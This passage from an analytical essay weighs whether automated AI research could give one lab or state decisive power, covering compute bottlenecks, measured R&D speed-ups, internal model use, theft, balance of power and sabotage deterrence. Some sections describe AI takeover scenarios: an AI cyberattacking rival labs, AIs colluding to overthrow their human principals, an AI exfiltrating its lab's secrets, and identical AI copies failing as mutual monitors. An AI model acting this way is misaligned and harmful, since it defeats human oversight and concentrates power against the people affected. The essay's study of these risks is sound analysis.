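| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on research compute and wages at AI developers, and its two models gave opposite answers. In the main model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. The alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to be about as large as the best current AI models, which makes them more expensive every year. It puts σ close to 0, so extra labour achieves almost nothing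 unless compute grows too. The data for both models are thin, particularly on wages and research compute.

Eth and Davidson respond to the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need in the past and could continue to do so. The same chips would then run more experiments each year. This argument works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but it is less convincing for ideas whose benefits appear only in very large ones.

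### Slow steps and human steps

Training a new model from scratch takes months, no matter how quickly AI comes up with ideas for it. Eth and Davidson think laboratories could shorten training runs as their algorithms improve, or avoid the delay by improving models they have already trained.

Work that only people can do also limits how much AI can speed up research. If people have to do a tenth of the work, and nothing else can make up for it, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI finishes the rest instantly. In a discussion by METR's Thomas Kwa of Anthropic's coding figures, a reader made the same point about programming. If half of a researcher's time goes on steps other than coding, and those steps are a strict bottleneck, unlimited coding speed can at most double the output of useful code.

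The limit rises if AI learns to do more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this effect from gains in efficiency. In its model, a 1 per cent improvement in technology increases the research each unit of compute can do by η per cent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. If μ is 0, AI becomes more efficient but people remain the bottleneck, whereas if μ is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the human share and so doubles the limit in the simple calculation above. The model leaves out compute bottlenecks, so a laboratory could satisfy its conditions and still run short of chips.

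### How much research AI did in 2026

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a few per cent in early 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Writing code is only part of research, and deciding what to try next is harder to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this skill at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude chose a next step at least as good as the human researcher's in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

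Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic was assessing itself, and it used its own models to rate the work, which may credit Claude too generously with leading research. If they were equally generous in both months, the increase would still be real, but its size would be uncertain.

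OpenAI uses a different measure, the days of work AI agents do for each day worked by a person. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by mid-August this ratio was 3.1 for OpenAI's research staff, and that the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge the results, and the company does not expect overall progress to increase as fast as measures such as the number of experiments.

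These figures measure activity, but a laboratory could run three times as many experiments without learning three times as much. METR, the evaluator whose data on task lengths Mozilla used, tried to measure the effect on progress. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The plausible range was 1.5 to 2.8 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

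METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI made its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is direct evidence of hoarding, and it suggests that Anthropic thinks its methods would be useful to its rivals.

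### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, calculated in three steps how much AI must be helping individual researchers if overall progress has doubled (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

- Capability grows through both better software and more training compute. If software used to contribute half of the growth and compute is growing no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
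- If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ is 1, labour must speed up by the square of this, or four- to ninefold.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is about tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic employees' informal estimates of the speed-up needed to double progress average about twelvefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had suggested fivefold, and attributed a figure of about eightfold to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It interpreted Anthropic as assuming about fortyfold.

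If staff work twelve times as fast and software is improving two to three times as fast, the formula above gives a σ between 0.5 and 1. That would rule out the most severe compute bottleneck but leave a substantial one. However, the staff estimates are weak evidence. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's employee survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

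A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that r is above 1. A laboratory gets a one-time boost when it first hands work to AI, and progress could then settle at the higher speed. Outsiders would need to track the speed-up over several generations of models to see whether it keeps rising, which would show that the feedback compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report to mean that no bottleneck has yet appeared, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The RAND model's parameter for self-reinforcing technology also depends on how much of any speed-up reaches the follower.

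### Who has the best research assistant

Followers can also automate their research, with models they build, buy or download. If everyone had the same models at the same time, automation would favour the laboratories with the most compute, and having trained the best model would give no extra advantage. The leader gains that extra advantage by using its best model before anyone else can.

Suppose a new model lets the leader do research twice as fast as it could without AI, while the best released model lets a follower work 1.5 times as fast. In three months of exclusive use, the leader does six months' worth of unaided research and the follower does four and a half. The follower needs another month to make up the difference. If the leader has a better model ready by the time it releases this one, and the same speeds apply, its lead grows by a month every three months.

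Laboratories use their models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes weeks or months of internal testing and use before a possible release. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says about seven months passed between the end of GPT-4's initial training and its release in 2023. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 among the models that their makers seem to have used before customers could, and adds that a company could keep a model to itself permanently.

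Thibault Sottiaux, the head of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, called the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Liberty quotes him saying that it made his team so productive that they brought some plans forward by about six months. Sottiaux was promoting a product his company had just released, and he was talking about software plans rather than new AI methods. Still, six months is large compared with how far open models lag behind.

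The delay before models are released may be getting longer, but the evidence is mixed. The wait for GPT-4 was already long, and some later models came out much faster. A delay of the same length also gives the leader a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Mowshowitz notes that when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

METR's figure was only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The difference could mean that Anthropic was accelerating more than the rest of the field, but METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The comparison therefore can't show whether automation has widened the lead.

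*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about what laboratories would do with models that could carry out AI research. Of the 20 participants who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release, though the sample is small. One participant predicted that companies would use their best model to train cheaper ones and sell only those, which would save money and make distillation harder for rivals. A company that did this could serve customers worldwide without giving any of them access to the model that did its research.

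Companies can also limit what customers do with released models, though withholding a model is more reliable. They already forbid competitors from distilling them, but stopping a rival from using a model to write code or plan experiments is harder, because the rival's requests look much like those of any other software company.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a law that would weaken the effect of exclusive use. A laboratory would have to wait, for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one, but it could keep the model private. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to release the model to the public during the wait, so rivals could use it in their own research for 90 days before its maker could use it to build a successor. Rivals would still have fewer chips to run it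 on. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users.

### Secrets in a laboratory with few people

An automated laboratory might also be better at keeping secrets. In the comments on Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that once AI systems do the research, almost no human will know the important details. A rival can't place a spy among AI systems in a data centre or hire one of them away. He also thought a laboratory with more advanced AI would be hard for its rivals to hack and could fairly easily stop its own AI from leaking secrets.

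Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought that AI spread mostly through products and announcements, as with OpenAI's o1. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier and colleagues give a similar account of the whole industry. They divide the history of language models into the eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one laboratory jumped ahead with a new approach, and others worked out what it had done and caught up.

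In each of those eras, the leader put its discovery into a product. Rivals learned from the product that the approach worked, and often got answers they could train on. If a laboratory kept its best research model private, rivals would have neither that evidence nor those answers. Results such as a mathematical proof might still show them what the model can do, but not how it was built. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest when a laboratory both automates its research and stops releasing its best models.

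OpenAI and Anthropic still employ people who understand their methods, and Mills found more than two dozen sources willing to talk about unreleased models. Those sources told the public that the models existed. That is less useful to a competitor than knowing how to make them, but the same sources may be willing to reveal other secrets.

Automation also makes theft more rewarding. A rival that steals a conventional laboratory's code still needs experts who understand it, but the weights of an automated researcher include that expertise. With enough chips, a rival that stole the weights would have both the product and the means to develop it further. Defences would have to hold all the time, including against the laboratory's own AI. An AI that can break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's unreleased model did at Hugging Face, might also be able to copy information out of its own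 laboratory.

A single theft helps a rival only for a while if the leader is improving fast. Suppose a rival steals the leader's model once a year and can't improve it, while the leader's capability doubles every two months. The two are level on the day of the theft, but by the next theft the leader is 64 times as capable as the rival. In practice, the rival would use the stolen model for research and so fall behind more slowly.

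Independent rediscovery is harder for a leader to prevent, because it requires no leak. A follower with its own automated researchers can search for the same improvements, and it will probably find many of them because laboratories train their models on similar data with similar methods. Its speed depends on how good its AI already is. Kokotajlo used *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, as a guide. In the scenario, when the leader's software research is running 100 times as fast as unaided human research, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. The scenario is a forecast and can't count as evidence, but it shows how a follower could have automated researchers and still be too slow.

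Rediscovery could still keep the lag constant, as it does for the follower in the first table, which stays three months behind without any help from the leader. But if r is above 1, the capability ratio would grow even with a constant lag. To keep the leader only twice as capable after ten doublings, the follower would have to cut its lag from three months to about one month if r is 1.2, and to about four days if r is 2.

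## Whether rivals, governments and other AIs would hold a leader back

A growing lead becomes domination only if nobody stops it. Other states could ally against the leader or threaten to sabotage its AI. If the leader is a company, its own government could take control of it. Other AI systems might also keep the leader in check.

### Alliances against the strongest state

According to balance-of-power theory, states prevent any one state from dominating the rest. When one becomes much stronger, the others ally against it, build up their own forces and copy whatever made it strong. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its best-known form in 1979, believed that it held in every century. Modern European history fits the theory well, since coalitions defeated both Napoleon and Nazi Germany.

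*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) covers older and non-European systems of states. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents eight case studies from the same project, two of them about Rome.

| State system | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria built an empire over most of the region |
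| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Greek cities repelled Persia's invasions |
| Mediterranean | Around 200 BCE | Rome was on its way to dominating the region |
| India | About 600–232 BCE | The Maurya Empire took over most of the subcontinent |
| China | Up to 221 BCE | The state of Qin conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs, the Incas and then Spain built empires |
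| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China led its neighbours but seldom tried to conquer them |

Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others, and it was the usual outcome in their eight cases. Those cases were selected, so they can't show how often balancing fails, but their book also includes a broader survey. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), the survey covers more than 40 state systems over 7,500 years and finds balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) reviews four books on the subject and also concludes that balance is not the normal condition.

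The book's introduction suggests several reasons why alliances fail. One is that every state would like the others to do the fighting. Suppose ten states would each lose 30 if a leader took over, and each can spend 5 to cut the chance of that by ten percentage points. Spending 5 reduces the group's expected loss by 30 but the spending state's own expected loss by only 3, so each state waits for the others to act.

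States may also disagree about which power is the greatest threat, and many fear a neighbour more than a stronger country further away. The leader can exploit this by offering some of its opponents a share of the gains. Rivals also find it difficult to copy the leader's reforms, because reforms that strengthen a state often hurt powerful people inside it.

Ancient China shows how much the leader's behaviour matters. Coalitions stopped two strong states, Wei and Qi, but failed against Qin. *Balancing in Ancient China* argues that Qin succeeded because it kept the others from seeing it as a common threat. It allied with distant states while attacking nearby ones, and made separate agreements that kept its opponents divided.

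An AI leader might provoke even less resistance than Qin. Levy and Thompson argue in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that European states united against strong land powers but not against leading sea powers, which wanted access to markets more than territory. A country that sells AI services worldwide is more like a sea power, so its customers may have little reason to ally against it until they depend on it too heavily to do so.

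Even when the weaker states unite, they can lose. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* finds that in three historical systems, each with three great powers, the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. But two of these systems were in China, and both ended with one dynasty ruling the whole country, in 280 and 589.

Coalitions also need time. Suppose a leader is twice as capable as each of five equal rivals, and that the rivals can simply add their capabilities together. The five then have two and a half times the leader's capability. If the leader's advantage over each of them doubles every six months, it will overtake all five combined in about eight months.

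### Pooling research and withholding supplies

If one country hoarded its AI discoveries, the others could share theirs with each other and shut it out. Kokotajlo considered this objection in 2019 and thought such a coalition would be harder to form than a trade embargo. An economy depends on millions of people, while progress in AI depends much more on a few exceptional researchers talking face to face.

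This argument has weakened as AI has taken over more of the research. Allies could share a trained model in an afternoon, and much of its makers' skill would come with it. They would have to trust one another, though, because a country can't take back weights from a partner that later changes sides.

Kokotajlo also remarked that a successful coalition is still one project, and that only a few people would control it. If 20 countries pool their research and overtake the leader, one project is still ahead of everyone else. The coalition has changed who wins without necessarily spreading power. Davidson's trading blocs have the same problem. A coalition would spread power more if every member kept its own copy of the best model and enough chips to run it.

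Countries without frontier laboratories may get further by withholding what the leader needs. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly half of the world's advanced AI computing capacity. Taiwan could demand access to the best models in return for chips, and the Netherlands could do the same with ASML's machines. European countries could also threaten to work with China if the United States refused to share.

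Davidson's most radical suggestion is a "kill switch" that would let American allies disable AI data centres in the United States if the country broke an agreement to share. He thinks this would make a breach less likely. But the United States would have to agree to the switch first, and would probably do so only while it still needed its allies' help. It would also have strong reason to look for a way around the switch afterwards.

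### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't match the leader may still be able to damage the leader's AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Every state expects this, so all of them should be deterred from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

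*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a state could sabotage a rival's AI development in escalating steps. It could start by launching cyberattacks or secretly corrupting the rival's model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or chip supply chains. It might do this because it fears that the rival will dominate it or lose control of its own AI.

Critics mostly doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. AI development has no such line, because a laboratory approaches a decisive lead through many improvements, most of which look like ordinary product development.

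AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the deterrence proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but can't detect a better algorithm running in an old one. Even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign spy agency would probably know less.

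A simple calculation shows why uncertainty is dangerous. A state gains from sabotage if:

p × s × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rival is about to become dominant, s is the chance that sabotage would prevent it, L is the loss if the rival became dominant, and C is the loss from attacking, including from retaliation. In the table, C is always 20.

| Loss if the rival dominates (L) | Chance that sabotage works (s) | How likely dominance must be before sabotage pays |
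|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | More than 40% |
| 100 | 20% | Sabotage never pays |
| 1,000 | 50% | More than 4% |

If sabotage seldom works, the threat of it isn't credible. But a state that thinks its survival is at stake might attack on slight suspicion, and its rival, expecting this, might attack first. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* raises both problems, questioning whether sabotage can stop progress and arguing that the huge stakes and the uncertainty would make deterrence unstable.

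Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn its AI lead into lasting dominance. They argue that if states are going to threaten sabotage anyway, they should agree on measures that make the threats more predictable. MIRI accepts that this proposal describes the strategic situation correctly, so much of the dispute is about whether the resulting deterrence would be stable.

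Deterrence probably works best early. A leader whose AI is much better at cybersecurity can protect its own laboratories and damage those of other countries, so rivals' threats weaken as its lead grows. Deterrence also mainly protects the few countries able to carry out such threats. Other countries might still have little influence over the United States or China, even if the standoff between the two were stable.

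### Can a government control the leading company?

A company is easier to restrain than a state, at least while its data centres, bank accounts and staff are in a country whose government wants to restrain it. The US licensing order of June 2026, for example, led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. A government can also tax a company's profits or seize its computers. A tax leaves the company with less money for chips but doesn't remove any technical lead it already has. Seizure transfers the lead to the state, and voters, courts and rivals then have to restrain the state.

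Companies have sometimes become rulers. The English East India Company took over much of India while buying influence in Parliament, which began to regulate it seriously in 1773. The British government did not take over the company's Indian territories until 1858. By then, Indians had lived under company rule for generations, and the takeover did not give them independence.

When Kokotajlo reviewed his 2019 essay, he imagined that an AI company might try to capture its government from within before the government could control it. In a Lawfare podcast recorded in August 2026, he suggested that a chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligent AIs might be able to "puppet" the US government.

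Davidson says in Gultasli's interview that leaders today need thousands of people to carry out their decisions. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and officials can question or delay one. If AI systems that followed every instruction replaced those people, one person could command a whole organisation. Davidson therefore wants AI systems in government to be able to refuse some orders. A president who replaced the civil service with obedient AI would pose the same danger, so giving the government control over AI companies solves only part of the problem.

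The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that a leader only months ahead could gain enough political influence to get its competitors banned, because elections are years apart. But governments are also slow to restrain a leader. If technology advances ten times as fast as before, then in the two years a law might take to pass, it will change as much as it used to in 20.

Governments also have to know what a company has built. The June order concerned models that Anthropic was already selling, and a government may find out about a private model much later. Kokotajlo was encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 AI employees said the government should be able to slow AI development. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. This suggests the leading companies don't all oppose government control, although supporting a power that doesn't yet exist commits them to little.

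### One dominant AI or many competing ones

If AI systems start pursuing goals of their own, other AIs could become the main restraint on a leader. Millidge contrasts two such futures. In "AI monotheism", one AI controls everything, as in Bostrom's singleton. In "AI polytheism", many AIs of roughly similar power compete and cooperate for a long time. They might be a handful of very powerful systems or an enormous population trading with one another.

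Millidge thinks one AI can win only if it doubles its own capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. He doubts this will happen while training a successor takes three to six months, since a leader with a short head start would complete only one or two rounds of improvement. He accepts that an AI might improve faster by learning as it works or by rewriting the software around the model.

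The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into control before others caught up. Millidge thinks the quickest way would be a cyberattack on rival laboratories. An AI that got into their systems could delete their models, or introduce small errors that their engineers would struggle to find. The leader's chances therefore depend heavily on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Even a leader that grows faster than everyone else might not win. Millidge compares this to strategy games in which players build empires. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps growing until nobody can resist, but human opponents tend to form a coalition against the leader, and the game often settles into two alliances of about equal strength.

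The historical record is less encouraging than the games. Millidge's explanation is that players can talk instantly and most want only to win, while historical rulers communicated slowly and had other aims. Advanced AIs might be more like the players, and so form alliances more easily. But they could still be tempted to leave it to others to resist the leader, and a clever leader could divide them.

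AI may also remove one of the old limits on empires, the difficulty of governing distant territory. Kaufman and colleagues expected empires to grow larger and more stable as their rulers got better at this. Millidge thinks AIs could exchange information far faster than people and might avoid the internal rivalries that weaken large organisations. If so, a dominant AI could manage a much larger organisation than any human government could.

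A balance among AIs would not necessarily leave people in charge. Millidge suggests that powerful AIs might avoid fighting by dividing resources in proportion to their strength, and people would have little strength to bargain with. Kokotajlo thinks AIs could also form a coalition and overthrow the humans they work for. Competition is a danger too, because an AI that uses resources to help people may lose to one that puts everything into growth.

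### When most of the AIs are copies

The number of AI systems is a poor guide to the number of independent actors. Suppose a million companies use four models, one of which does 70 per cent of the work while the others do 10 per cent each. Economists often measure concentration by squaring the shares, adding them up and dividing 1 by the total. The result here is about 1.9, so this market is about as concentrated as one with two equal models.

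Copies of the same AI also make poor supervisors of one another. If five different AIs each have an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous plan, the chance that all five miss it is about 3 per cent. If the five are copies with exactly the same blind spots, that chance is 50 per cent, the same as for one copy alone.

But identical models can serve opposing interests. Two lawyers from the same school can represent opposite sides in court, and two companies can use the same model to negotiate with each other. The companies remain separate actors if the model reliably does what its user wants, but if it puts its own goals above its instructions, both sides may in effect have the same negotiator. The developer could also alter every copy it hosts with a single update.

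Open weights help with this last problem, because a developer can't change copies that users have downloaded. Users can also train their copies further, which may make the copies less alike. But distillation tends to make models more alike, since a model trained on another's answers may pick up some of its habits and errors.

### Whether equals would stay equal

*Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* imagines a society of equally intelligent AIs, none of them greedy, that share a limited supply of compute. One uses its share well, gets slightly ahead, and uses its advantage to get more compute. It may foresee that its dominance will eventually ruin the society, but it carries on because others will suffer first. The essay assumes that small advantages grow and doesn't show that they would.

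A standard probability model shows when small advantages grow. Two identical AIs start with one unit of compute each, and every new unit goes to one of them. An AI's chance of getting the next unit is proportional to its current compute raised to the power g.

| Value of g | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Each AI ends up with about half |
| Exactly 1 | Any split is equally likely, so one AI gets more than 90 per cent a fifth of the time |
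| Above 1 | One AI eventually gets every new unit |

Neither AI is better than the other, so when g is above 1, early luck decides which one wins. When g is exactly 1, their final shares tend to be closer to equal if both start with more units. If each began with 100, its final share would fall between 43 and 57 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.

Davidson and Millidge disagree about the returns to compute, which affect the likely value of g. Davidson thinks AI development has increasing returns, so a project with a tenth of the compute is less than a tenth as useful. Millidge notes that each further improvement in training takes a large increase in resources, which suggests diminishing returns. Both could be right, because they measure different things. Extra compute may improve a model only slightly, but a slightly better model can still win most of the customers or find a security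 flaw first.

Rules could stop one AI from taking everything. The essay about the society of geniuses suggests that its members would accept a limit on whoever ends up ahead, since none of them knows who that will be. They would have to agree before a clear leader emerged. Capping only compute would not be enough, because the leader could look for an advantage in data or algorithms, or gain influence over the people who write the rules.

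### What would make a plural outcome last

Several actors can remain independent only if they can respond before the leader's advantage grows from noticeable to unbeatable. The five rivals in the example had eight months. If forming an alliance takes two years, either growth has to be slower or the rivals have to agree in advance what they will do.

Outsiders would also need to know about models that haven't been released. Several countries or companies would have to control things the leader can't easily replace, such as chip factories. The advantages of size would have to be small enough, or sufficiently offset by rules, that bigger projects don't keep absorbing the rest. AIs used to check one another would need to have different weaknesses and be controlled by different parties.

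Some of these conditions conflict. Copying the leader keeps followers close but can make their models more alike. Inspectors who report on private models may warn rivals in time of a dangerous lead, but their reports could also reveal how the models work or show a saboteur where to strike.
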